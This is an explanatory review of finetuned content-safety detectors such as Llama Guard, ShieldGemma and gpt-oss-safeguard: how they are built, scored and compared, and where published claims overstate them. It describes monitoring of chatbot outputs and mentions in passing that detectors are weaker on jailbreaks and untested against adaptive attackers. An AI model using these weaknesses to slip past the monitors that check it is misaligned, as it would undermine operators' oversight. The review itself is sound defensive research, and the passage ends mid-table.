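# Finetuning language models to detect undesirable behaviour: methods, cost and coverage

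## What a finetuned detector does and how detectors are scored

A finetuned detector is a language model further trained on labelled examples to sort text into acceptable and unacceptable. Companies that offer chatbots run such a detector alongside the chatbot to check users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Any model whose conversations are checked this way is called the monitored model. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are the best-known finetuned detectors.

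*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the task with a short exchange. A user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot answers, "Go to the zoo, steal one." The detector receives a single block of text containing an instruction that specifies whose words to judge, a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the format of the verdict. If the detector is judging the user's words, which is called prompt classification, the correct output is "safe", since there is nothing wrong with the question. If it is judging the chatbot's answer, which is called response classification, the correct output is "unsafe", followed on a second line by the code for criminal planning. The list of categories is the safety policy, the written rules for what counts as a violation. Since the policy is part of the input, an operator can change it without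 retraining the detector, but only a test can show how well the verdicts follow the new wording.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates every list using the other tokens. These intermediate lists are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every token that could come next, and it produces text by picking one such token after another. Training sets the model's parameters, which are the numbers inside the layers that determine how the lists are recalculated. Finetuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples to adjust the parameters to one task. For Llama Guard, an example is a block like the one about the tiger, with the correct verdict. Because "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens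 for this model, the probability of "unsafe" as the first token of the answer serves as a score between 0 and 1.

### Four ways to detect

A finetuned detector needs labelled data, a training run and a second model that runs on every conversation. A prompted classifier needs only the second model, a general language model that the operator gives the text and a question about it, without training it for the task. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built a prompted classifier by supplying two possible endings, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other calling it low-stakes, and comparing the probabilities the model assigned to each.

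A probe also removes the need for a second model. It is a very small classifier that researchers train on the activations the monitored model already computes when it answers, and training it leaves the monitored model unchanged. McKenzie and colleagues used activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. A probe adds very little computation, but only someone who runs the monitored model can access its activations.

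The remaining option is to train the monitored model itself to classify its conversations or report on its own behaviour. In the Anthropic study *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues describe considerable drawbacks to this: the training may have side effects on the model's other work, developers have less flexibility to patch the safeguard, and an already complicated training process becomes more so. They tested a compromise, the partially retrained detector, which shares most of the monitored model's layers and retrains only the last ones on a separate branch.

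### Moderation tools before 2023

Automatic moderation predates today's chatbots. In 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API, an online service that scored comments for toxicity, defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to drive people out of a discussion. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study it. Perspective scored each short text without the surrounding conversation and ignored everything after the first 501 characters. The standard model that Lees, Sorensen and colleagues developed for the service (*A New Generation of Perspective API*, 2022) has about 102 million parameters, a size they chose for speed. Llama Guard has 7 billion, roughly seventy times as many. Perspective's last day is December 31, 2026,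 according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

OpenAI opened a similar service, its moderation endpoint, in 2022. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the model behind it as a lightweight model related to GPT, with one output for each of eight categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, plus the most serious forms of the first three. None of these categories covers advice on how to steal.

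Inan and colleagues gave four reasons why this generation of tools was poorly suited to conversations with AI. None of the tools treated assessing the user's words and assessing the chatbot's words as separate tasks. Each tool enforced one fixed policy. Operators could use the tools only through the provider's service, so they could not finetune them for their own purposes. The underlying models were also small.

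Evidence from the same year supports the complaint, though it suggests that training data mattered at least as much as size. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected about 10,000 messages that people sent to Vicuna, an open chatbot, and judged 7.1% of them toxic. With the providers' recommended settings, OpenAI's endpoint flagged 11.7% of the toxic messages and Perspective API flagged 2.7%. Lin and colleagues attribute these low rates to a difference in style, because people state their views on social media but ask questions and give instructions to a chatbot, where a harmful request can look friendly. When they trained RoBERTa-base, a model about as small as Perspective's, on half of their collection, it found 68.7% of the toxic messages in the other half, compared with 37.2% when it was trained on six older datasets combined.

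OpenAI has since dealt with part of the criticism. Its *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced a replacement based on the much larger GPT-4o, with a new category for advice on wrongdoing, such as "how to shoplift". OpenAI's current developer guide describes separate results for a model's input and output. However, OpenAI still chooses the categories, and a refusal that discusses harmful content can be flagged.

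### Thresholds and errors

To turn scores into decisions, the operator picks a threshold and flags every case that scores above it. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of bad cases that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate.

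A recall figure means little without its threshold. In ToxicChat, Perspective API had a precision of 90.9% but a recall of only 2.7% at the recommended threshold of 0.7. Lin and colleagues also used the tool to reduce hand labelling. They set the threshold at about 0.04, treated every message below it as harmless and labelled the rest by hand. In a trial, this missed only 1 in 48 toxic messages but left about 40% of all messages for people to read.

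Thresholds also go out of date. Hartmann and colleagues note that a later version of Perspective API labelled 49% fewer prompts toxic than an earlier version had in the same well-known test set. OpenAI warns developers that rules they build on its scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model.

### A worked example with rare harm

Bad cases are usually rare. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled prompts from OpenAI's users and hateful content with threats in 0.017%. Suppose a service handles one million conversations, 1 in 10,000 of them harmful, and its detector has a recall of 50% at a false positive rate of 1%.

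| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 9,999 | 10,049 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,901 | 989,951 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The detector catches 50 harmful conversations and raises 9,999 false alarms. Its precision is 50 divided by 10,049, or about 0.5%. In general, with *p* for the share of harmful cases, *R* for recall and *F* for the false positive rate:

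precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

When *p* is this small, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 1%, whereas lowering the false positive rate to 0.1%, with recall still at 50%, would raise it to almost 5%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is useless here because a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time, compared with 99% for the detector in the table. Markov and colleagues gave up accuracy as a measure of label quality for the same reason when they audited their human labellers.

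Whether 9,999 false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens to a flagged conversation. If the service blocks it, about 200 innocent users are turned away for every harmful conversation stopped. If the service instead sends it to a second, more careful detector, an arrangement called a two-stage detector or cascade, the false alarms only use extra computation. The second detector checks about 1% of the traffic, so even if it needs a hundred times as much computation per conversation as the first, it only doubles the total. McKenzie and colleagues make the same distinction. They consider neither their probes nor most of the language models they tested fit to act alone where false positives directly affect users, but they accept much higher false positive rates where a flag leads to further analysis. A second stage cannot catch the 50 harmful conversations that the first stage missed.

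### Scores that summarise many thresholds

When researchers want one number that does not depend on a threshold, they most often use AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random bad case higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not change with the share of bad cases in the data. This makes it easy to compare across datasets, but it also means AUROC does not measure precision.

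AUROC is also insensitive to performance at low false positive rates. Rates between 0 and 1% take up one hundredth of the curve's width and can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. A detector could miss every bad case in that range, catch every one beyond it, and still have an AUROC of 0.99. In practice the gap between AUROC and recall at low false positive rates is less extreme but large enough to matter. The best probes of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on test data unlike their training data, yet at a false positive rate of 1% the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model 55%. Their test sets were half high-stakes and half low-stakes. With that balance, the probe's 43% recall gives a precision of about 98%, but in the million conversations above it would give 0.4%.

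Recall at a 1% false positive rate, the figure just quoted, measures the part of the curve that matters in use, but it depends on few cases. With 1,000 harmless test conversations, the ten that happen to score highest set the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues considered recall at a single point too noisy and ordinary AUROC unreliable at low false positive rates, so they used log-space AUROC instead. They plotted recall against the logarithm of the false positive rate, from 0.1% to 10%, which gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. The area under this curve, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the average recall over the whole range. Pure guessing scores about 0.02 on this measure and 0.5 on ordinary AUROC, so the two are not interchangeable.

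AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, focuses on the bad cases, and both Markov and colleagues and Inan and colleagues use it. AUPRC depends on how common bad cases are, because precision does. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on prompts from its developers' own test set and 0.626 on ToxicChat. But nearly half of the prompts its developers labelled were unsafe, against 7% in ToxicChat, so random guessing would score roughly 0.48 on the first and 0.07 on the second. Part of the drop is therefore due to the rarity of toxic messages in ToxicChat, not to the detector. Comparisons within one test set avoid this problem. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own traffic, Markov and colleagues obtained an AUPRC for self-harm of 0.063 after training on public data, and 0.621 after adding synthetic examples and labelled traffic from the service.

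### What different kinds of evidence can show

Developers' own tests, such as the one behind Llama Guard's 0.945, show close to the best a detector can do, because the test follows the same policy and comes from the same source as the training data. Training experiments, in which researchers change the data or the model and keep everything else fixed, can show why a detector works, as the comparison of the two versions of RoBERTa-base did for training data.

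Researchers can calculate how much computation a detector needs or time how long it takes to run. The calculations count FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, so researchers can compare designs independently of the machine. Timings capture the delays that users notice, but they apply only to particular hardware and software.

Head-to-head experiments run several detectors on the same cases to test whether a finetuned detector, which costs more, also detects better. Their weakness is that the results depend on how much effort went into each detector. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that they did not search exhaustively for good training settings, and suspect that this hurt the performance of one of their finetuned models.

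Tests under new conditions measure the effect of distribution shift, a difference between a detector's training data and the data it processes in use. A fixed test set doesn't show how well a detector works against an attacker who adapts to it. Cunningham and colleagues tested probes on attacks by people who were trying to defeat other classifiers and knew nothing of the probes, so the results may overstate how well the probes work. Reports from deployed systems involve real users and real base rates. They can give fairly accurate counts of false alarms, but recall is much harder to establish because it depends on how many harmful conversations nobody flagged.

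## How Llama Guard and ShieldGemma were built and tested

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, and Google released ShieldGemma in 2024. Both teams wrote a safety policy, collected examples, had people label them, and finetuned an open language model on about 10,500 of them. Meta started from messages that people had written, whereas Google had a language model write most of its examples. Meta's later Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and handles text and images (*Model Cards & Prompt formats*), and a later version of Google's ShieldGemma has 4 billion parameters and labels images (*ShieldGemma model card*).

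### Llama Guard's policy and input

Inan and colleagues wrote a policy with six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated or controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. When a person expresses an intent to harm themselves, even a supportive reply counts as a violation if it does not point to health resources. Criminal planning covers crimes that the other categories leave out, such as arson, kidnapping and theft, so a message that encourages violence belongs under violence and hate. Inan and colleagues present the list as a sample because the industry has no standard one, and they do not claim that it covers every risk.

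The input to Llama Guard consists of the guidelines (the numbered categories with their descriptions), the type of classification, the conversation and the output format. One model can judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's, with only a small change of wording in the type of classification. The conversation can be a single exchange or a longer one. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* for the first Llama Guard, when the detector judges a user's message, the operator must leave out the chatbot's reply to that message.

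The score comes from the first token alone, so the operator doesn't need to generate the category codes that follow. To score a single category, the operator lists only that category in the guidelines and again reads the probability of "unsafe".

An operator should not treat these scores as accurate probabilities. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that nine finetuned detectors, tested on twelve public test sets, tended to be overconfident. For example, fewer than nine in ten cases with a score of 0.9 may be violations. The problem was worse on jailbreaks, messages worded to get around a model's safeguards. An operator who wants a certain precision therefore has to use labelled data to find the threshold.

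### Llama Guard's data and training

Inan and colleagues took their prompts from Anthropic's published data on human preferences about harmlessness, keeping only the first message of each conversation. One of Meta's internal Llama models then wrote new replies, some cooperative and some refusals. Meta's red team, the staff who try to provoke harmful behaviour in its models, labelled each prompt and each reply as safe or unsafe and assigned a category. Meta adds in the detector's model card that some prompts came from its own red-team exercises and that jailbreaking techniques helped elicit harmful replies.

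The dataset had 13,997 prompts, each with a reply. About 48% of the prompts and 53% of the replies were unsafe. Criminal planning accounted for 3,915 of the 6,769 unsafe prompts, while suicide and self-harm accounted for 89. A random split put about 10,500 pairs in the training set and 3,500 in the test set, which left only around 22 suicide and self-harm prompts to test on. All the finetuning data was in English, and Inan and colleagues do not guarantee adequate performance in other languages.

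Llama Guard is a finetuned version of Llama 2 7B, the smallest of the three available sizes, chosen mainly to keep the cost of running the detector low. Training took 500 steps, roughly one pass through the data, on a single machine with eight A100 GPUs. Each step adjusts the parameters once, after a small batch of examples.

### Teaching the model to use the list of categories

If every example listed all six categories in the same order, a detector could do well on these labels without using the guidelines, just by learning which kinds of text the red team had labelled unsafe. Inan and colleagues altered the training examples to prevent this.

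With the full list of categories, the correct verdict for the tiger answer, "Go to the zoo, steal one", is "unsafe" with the code for criminal planning. In some copies of an example like this one, the developers removed a random number of categories that the text did not violate, such as sexual content, and kept the verdict. In others, they removed every category that the text did violate and changed the verdict to "safe". The conversation is identical in all these copies, so the model can only get them all right by checking whether criminal planning is on the list. The developers also shuffled the numbering, so criminal planning might be category 3 in one example and category 5 in the next, and the model had to find the code in the list it was given.

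The developers' own results by category are the best evidence that this worked. To score Llama Guard on a category, Inan and colleagues listed only that category in the guidelines and counted all examples that didn't violate it as negative, including those that violated the other five.

| Category | Unsafe prompts in the data | Unsafe replies in the data | AUPRC, prompts | AUPRC, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
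| Violence and hate | 1,750 | 1,909 | 0.857 | 0.835 |
| Sexual content | 283 | 347 | 0.692 | 0.787 |
| Criminal planning | 3,915 | 4,292 | 0.927 | 0.933 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 166 | 222 | 0.798 | 0.716 |
| Regulated or controlled substances | 566 | 581 | 0.944 | 0.922 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 89 | 96 | 0.842 | 0.943 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector had a precision of 77% and a recall of 91% for prompts about controlled substances. These make up 8% of all unsafe prompts, so if the detector had ignored the list and flagged every unsafe prompt, its precision for the category would have been about 8%. Sexual content was the weakest category for prompts, with a precision of 64% and a recall of 81%.

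Removing and renumbering categories teaches the model what to do when one of six familiar categories is missing, but gives it no practice with a new category or with a stricter or looser version of an old one. Inan and colleagues published no comparison with a model trained on unaltered examples, so the size of the benefit is unknown. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) went further and trained a later detector on policies that contradict one another.

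### Llama Guard's results

On its developers' test set, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for replies. OpenAI's moderation endpoint scored 0.764 and 0.769 on the same data, and Perspective API scored 0.728 and 0.699. Inan and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a prompted classifier too. It gave no probabilities, so they compared verdicts at a fixed threshold of 0.5. GPT-4 found 95% of the unsafe prompts, against Llama Guard's 86%, but raised more false alarms, with a precision of 72% against 88%. On replies, Llama Guard had both higher recall and higher precision.

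The test followed Llama Guard's own policy, whereas the other tools were enforcing different ones. OpenAI's endpoint, for example, had no category for weapons and found only 6% of the prompts about guns. The wide gaps therefore reflect differences in policy as well as in detection ability, and an operator with a different policy should expect smaller gaps.

Llama Guard lost its advantage on OpenAI's public test set, released by Markov and colleagues, which contains 1,680 passages labelled under OpenAI's categories. Llama Guard scored 0.847 on it and OpenAI's endpoint scored 0.856. ToxicChat is a more neutral test because none of the three tools was trained on it. Llama Guard scored highest there, with 0.626, against 0.588 for OpenAI's endpoint and 0.532 for Perspective.

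Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia later ran Llama Guard themselves for *AEGIS*. They obtained 0.845 on OpenAI's set, almost exactly the published figure, but their 0.664 on ToxicChat differed from the published figure by nearly four points. That difference is as large as Llama Guard's published lead over OpenAI's endpoint on ToxicChat. Neither run is evidence against the lead, but small differences between figures from separate papers deserve little weight.

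### Adapting Llama Guard to other policies

Inan and colleagues used OpenAI's set to test how well Llama Guard works with a new policy. With its own six categories in the input, Llama Guard scored 0.837. Replacing them with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions raised the score to 0.847. Adding two to four examples per category, including harmless texts that resemble violations, raised it to 0.872, which was higher than the score of OpenAI's own endpoint.

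Changing only the policy text thus raised the score by one point. This may not be strong evidence about the detector, because the two policies agree on most of what is unsafe and the score measured only the overall verdict. There is no sign that the target policy helped on ToxicChat. Ghosh and colleagues got a better result there with Llama Guard's original categories than Inan and colleagues did with ToxicChat's own definition, although other differences between the set-ups may explain this.

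*Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test of a successor, Llama Guard 3 8B. The test used cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, with the governing rule in place of the usual categories. The researchers then deleted the rule, swapped it for one from another area, or reversed its obligations by changing "must" to "must not". The detector changed its verdict in about 1% of cases. With the correct rule in place, its accuracy was 51%, barely above chance, because it judged nearly every case compliant. Four general language models with no special training for the task were 90 to 92% accurate.

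The general models also changed their verdicts in only 7 to 9% of cases. A model can often infer the answer from the facts of a case, so an unchanged verdict does not prove that it ignored the rule. The rules were also very different from anything in Llama Guard's training, and Sadhu and colleagues had to work around its normal input format to supply them. Even so, the near-chance accuracy shows operators that writing a rule into the input does not guarantee that a detector will apply it.

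Further finetuning adapts the detector more reliably. Inan and colleagues trained both Llama Guard and the original Llama 2 7B on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the ToxicChat training data. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the data to match Llama 2 trained on all of it. Lin and colleagues put about 5,000 messages in the training half, so Llama Guard needed roughly 4,000 fewer labelled messages.

Part of this head start may come from Llama Guard already knowing the output format. Before any training on ToxicChat, Llama 2 did not produce "safe" or "unsafe" in the required form, and Inan and colleagues entered its score as zero. It had to learn the format as well as the task. Llama Guard had also already been trained on 10,500 labelled examples, so it used more labelled data in total than Llama 2 did. An operator who downloads the finished detector still needs less labelling, because Meta has already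 paid for the first round.

Ghosh and colleagues give a more detailed picture of what such retraining changes. They trained Llama Guard on 11,000 examples labelled under Nvidia's policy and tested it on other examples from the same collection. AUPRC barely moved, from 0.930 to 0.941. F1 rose from 0.62 to 0.85. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* at one threshold:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. The original detector already ranked harmful texts above harmless ones almost as well as the retrained version did, but its threshold was wrong for the new policy. An operator could probably have gained much of the improvement by moving the threshold, using a few hundred labelled examples and no training.

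Some of the gain also depended on how the team labelled ambiguous texts. The version with an F1 of 0.85 was trained to label them unsafe. A second version, trained to label them safe, had an F1 of 0.76 and the same AUPRC.

### ShieldGemma's synthetic examples

In *ShieldGemma*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to produce training data with less human effort. They argue that real conversations contain few violations and raise privacy concerns, so they had Gemini, Google's main family of language models, write most of the examples and used people mainly to label a selection.

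A language model first proposed topics and subtopics on which a chatbot might be led into hate speech, harassment, sexual content or dangerous content, along with formats such as an email, a tweet or a list of frequently asked questions. The model then combined these into requests. Given hate speech, the topic "chef", the subtopic "stereotype", the format "report" and the location UK, it wrote a message from a restaurant worker who wants a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are. Human raters later decided whether such messages broke the policy. For half of the data, another model wrote a reply. The resulting dataset had 50,000 user messages and 50,000 pairs of message and reply, all in English.

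Text generated from a recipe tends to be repetitive. To reduce this, Zeng and colleagues repeatedly showed batches of examples to a model that suggested how to make their meaning and sentence structure more varied. A second model wrote new examples from the suggestions. They used a similar loop to make examples more difficult, and the two loops together added 20,000 examples. Another 14,000 came from Anthropic's data, bringing the total to 134,000.

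Having people label all of them would have defeated the purpose. Zeng and colleagues selected 15,000 with a method called Cluster-Margin, which looks for examples that are both uncertain and different from one another:

1. A small language model, BERT, turns each text into a list of numbers, and an algorithm groups texts whose lists are similar.
2. Gemma 1, an earlier Google model, estimates the probability *p* that each text violates a policy. The margin is the distance of *p* from 0.5. A text with *p* = 0.55 has a margin of 0.05 and is a good candidate, while one with *p* = 0.98 has a margin of 0.48.
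3. The method favours texts with the smallest margins, but keeps 10% of the high-margin ones in case Gemma 1 is confidently wrong.
4. It then takes texts from each group in turn, so that no single kind of example dominates.

Three raters labelled each selected example, and the majority vote determined its label. When labelling replies, the raters also saw the user's message. Zeng and colleagues used 10,500 examples for training, to match the number used for Llama Guard, and kept 4,500 for testing.

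Zeng and colleagues then expanded the training data again to reduce bias. A language model searched for words for gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation or religion and replaced them with others of the same kind, such as one nationality for another. People removed the bad results, and the rest kept the label of the original. Training on both versions should make a detector less likely to treat the mention of a particular group as a sign of harm. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that verdicts may still differ when one group is swapped for another, and they attribute this to bias in the text used to pretrain the underlying models.

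### ShieldGemma's questions and scores

The team finetuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters for 4,000 steps of 16 examples each. The policy covers the four types of harm above and two others, violence and obscenity/profanity. The generated data targeted only the first four, and the raters found just 70 cases of violence and 40 of obscenity among the 4,500 test examples. Zeng and colleagues report separate results for each of the four targeted types.

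Unlike Llama Guard's input, ShieldGemma's covers only one type of harm. The prompt tells the model that it is a policy expert, presents the user's message and, if necessary, the chatbot's reply, states one principle such as the ban on hate speech, and asks whether the text violates it. The answer must begin with "Yes" or "No". To check a conversation for several harms, the operator runs the model once for each and takes the highest score, which makes the check more expensive.

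ShieldGemma's input format does not make retraining necessary for a new policy, although Chakrabarti and colleagues class it as a detector with predefined policies that would need retraining to add one. ShieldGemma did well when Zeng and colleagues tested it with OpenAI's definitions in place of their own principles, but OpenAI's categories overlap heavily with the ones in training.

The score compares the probabilities of the two possible first tokens. Zeng and colleagues write the formula with logarithms of these probabilities, and it is equivalent to:

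score = (P(Yes)^(1/*T*) + *α*) / (P(Yes)^(1/*T*) + P(No)^(1/*T*) + 2*α*)

The operator chooses the constants *α* and *T*, the temperature. For the published results, *T* was 1 and *α* was 0, so the score was P(Yes) divided by the sum of P(Yes) and P(No). If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The remaining 0.2, spread over all other tokens, does not affect the score.

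Raising the temperature pulls scores towards 0.5. With *T* = 2, the same example scores about 0.63. This changes how confident the scores look but not the order of the cases, so AUPRC stays the same. The constant *α* also pulls scores towards 0.5, but most strongly when the model puts little probability on either answer. If "Yes" has a probability of only 0.06 and "No" has 0.02, the score is still 0.75 with *α* = 0, but it falls to 0.57 with *α* = 0.1, compared with 0.70 in the first example.

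Google's *Model Page* calls this use of the detector "scoring mode". Zeng and colleagues strongly advise against using ShieldGemma to chat, because it had no safety training for conversation and may produce harmful text. Inan and colleagues give a similar warning about Llama Guard.

### ShieldGemma's results and the 10.8% claim

Zeng and colleagues tested their models on the 4,500 examples they had held back and on the two public datasets that Inan and colleagues had used. The first table gives F1 and the second gives AUPRC, where available. WildGuard is a 7-billion-parameter detector from the Allen Institute for AI, published shortly before in *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024).

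| F1 | OpenAI's set | ToxicChat | ShieldGemma prompts | ShieldGemma replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.812 | 0.704 | 0.825 | 0.743 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.821 | 0.694 | 0.828 | 0.753 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.805 | 0.729 | 0.830 | 0.758 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 0.790 | 0.254 | 0.782 | – |
| Llama Guard 7B | 0.758 | 0.616 | – | – |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.779 | 0.656 |
| GPT-4 | 0.705 | 0.683 | 0.810 | 0.713 |

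| AUPRC | OpenAI's set | ToxicChat | ShieldGemma prompts | ShieldGemma replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.887 | 0.778 | 0.887 | 0.802 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.907 | 0.782 | 0.894 | 0.817 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.886 | 0.811 | 0.883 | 0.806 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 0.856 | 0.588 | 0.840 | – |
| Llama Guard 7B | 0.847 | 0.626 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 0.847 | 0.749 |

The columns for ShieldGemma's own prompts and replies have the same weakness as Llama Guard's test on its own data. The test examples came from the same generator, selection method and raters as the training examples. They are also unusually hard, because the selection favoured texts on which Gemma 1's predictions were uncertain. ShieldGemma's score of 0.894 therefore does not show that it is worse than Llama Guard, which scored 0.945 on a different set, and neither figure predicts performance on ordinary traffic.

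GPT-4 came close to the 9B model on this test data without any training for the task. Its F1 on prompts was 1.8 points lower, and its AUPRC was 4.7 points lower on prompts and 6.8 points lower on replies. GPT-4 did worst at telling harms apart, and labelled 76% of the hate speech as harassment too. Zeng and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfavourable to GPT-4, because they had trained their own models on similar data.

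The ShieldGemma paper's main claim is that ShieldGemma beats Llama Guard by 10.8% in AUPRC on public test sets. This figure is the difference in percentage points between two averages. ShieldGemma 9B averages 0.8445 over OpenAI's set and ToxicChat, and Llama Guard averages 0.7365. The gap is much larger on ToxicChat (15.6 points) than on OpenAI's set (6.0 points).

Zeng and colleagues took Llama Guard's AUPRC scores for this comparison from Inan and colleagues instead of running the model themselves. These scores include the 0.626 on ToxicChat that Ghosh and colleagues had already exceeded. With the figures from the Nvidia rerun, the average gap shrinks to 9.0 points, which is still a clear lead. That lead reflects a newer and somewhat larger underlying model as well as better data, so it is not a measure of what the synthetic examples contributed.

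ShieldGemma's claimed 4.3% advantage over WildGuard is measured in F1, because WildGuard gives verdicts without probabilities. Of the two public test sets, ShieldGemma 9B is 10.0 points ahead on OpenAI's but slightly behind on ToxicChat, where it scores 0.694 and WildGuard scores 0.708. ToxicChat contains only about 720 toxic messages, so that 1.4-point gap could easily be chance.

The F1 comparison also favours ShieldGemma in a way the averages don't show. Zeng and colleagues report optimal F1 for their own models, which is the F1 at whichever threshold works best on the test data. Their F1 figures for the other detectors on the public sets match those of Rao and colleagues, who did not choose thresholds this way. The effect must be large for OpenAI's endpoint on ToxicChat, because a detector with an AUPRC of 0.588 can reach a far higher F1 than 0.254 with a well-chosen threshold. An operator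 who adopts ShieldGemma will not know the best threshold in advance and can expect a somewhat lower F1 than the table gives.

WildGuard's result on ToxicChat probably depends heavily on a small part of its training data. Rao and colleagues trained it on 86,759 items, of which 1,888 (about 2%) were messages that real users had sent to chatbots. When they left those out and trained again, F1 on ToxicChat fell by 10.3 points, more than the 9.2-point gap between WildGuard and Llama Guard on that test. Lin and colleagues had found the same sensitivity in a much smaller model when they trained it on other kinds of text.

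### What the larger models add

ShieldGemma's three sizes share their data and training method, so comparing them isolates the effect of size fairly well. The 27B model has more than thirteen times as many parameters as the 2B model, but its AUPRC averaged over the two public sets is only 1.6 points higher. That gain comes entirely from ToxicChat, where the 27B model scores 3.3 points higher, while the two are level on OpenAI's set. On ShieldGemma's own prompts, the largest model is slightly worse than the smallest. The 9B model has the highest AUPRC on three of the four test sets. Zeng and colleagues report that the larger models generalise slightly better to new harm types and styles of text, but they say that this needs more experiments.

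Even the 2B model beats Llama Guard on both public sets, by 4.0 points on OpenAI's and by 11.4 on ToxicChat using the higher score from Nvidia. It has less than a third as many parameters and was trained on about the same number of selected examples. The newer base model, the choice of examples and asking about one harm at a time could each explain the difference, and no published experiment separates their effects. One hint comes from Rao and colleagues, who tried several base models for their own detector, found only small differences and credited the training data. For an operator who must run a detector on every message, the 2B version seems a sensible starting point, and a larger one is worth the extra computation only if it performs sufficiently better on the operator's own traffic.

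## Later detectors: new policies, reasoning and transfer between harms

The first versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma read a finished message and give a one-token verdict, using a policy close to the one in their training data. Some newer detectors accept any written policy, others reason through a case before giving a verdict, and others score a reply while the chatbot is still generating it. Meta and Google have also extended their detectors to images.

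### Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 2

Meta built Llama Guard 2 on Llama 3 8B and Llama Guard 3, which supports eight languages, on Llama 3.1 8B. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared the first three versions of Llama Guard on public test sets. F1 on replies rose from 0.583 in version 1 to 0.670 in version 2, then fell to 0.650 in version 3. F1 on prompts fell from 0.649 to 0.636, then rose to 0.685.

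Llama Guard 4, the current version, does not seem better than version 3 at checking text, despite its larger size. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured F1 scores on prompts of 0.655 for Llama Guard 4 and 0.688 for Llama Guard 3. On replies, the scores were 0.644 and 0.651. The test sets contain no images and follow other organisations' policies, so they do not measure part of what Meta added in version 4.

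Google's current image detector, *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), is a finetuned version of Gemma 3 4B. Its three default policies cover sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and violence or gore. Google's team generated about 10,000 images per policy and added 120,000 real images from the web, keeping those whose captions a text detector scored as at least slightly suspicious. To get more borderline cases, the team also wrote image prompts that the first ShieldGemma and a much larger Gemini-based rater labelled differently.

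Gemini 2 Flash replaced human raters for the labelling, using the written policy and a few examples. Half of the training examples required the detector to answer only "Yes" or "No", and the other half also required a short reason.

On Google's own test images, which came from its own image generator, the detector's F1 was 0.886 for sexual content, 0.937 for dangerous content and 0.850 for violence. These scores are 5 to 10 points above Gemma 3 4B without the finetuning. On an outside collection that Google relabelled under its own policy, the detector's F1 for sexual content was 0.642, still well above Gemma 3's 0.504. Operators can write other policies into the input, but Google finetuned the detector only for these three.

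### Detectors that read a written policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, finetuned versions of its open gpt-oss models with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. The operator supplies a policy and a text, and the model writes out its reasoning and then a verdict. The operator can change the rules by editing the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) suggests uses that no standard list of harms would cover, such as detecting posts about cheating on a gaming forum or reviews that look fake on a product review site.

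The model is an open version of Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by reinforcement learning, giving it policies and texts to label and rewarding it when its label matched the judgement of human experts. The experts supplied the judgements, and Safety Reasoner had to find reasoning that led to them.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the finetuned models with the originals on three tests.

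| Model | Right on every policy | F1, OpenAI's set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 0.787 | 0.759 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 0.829 | 0.799 |
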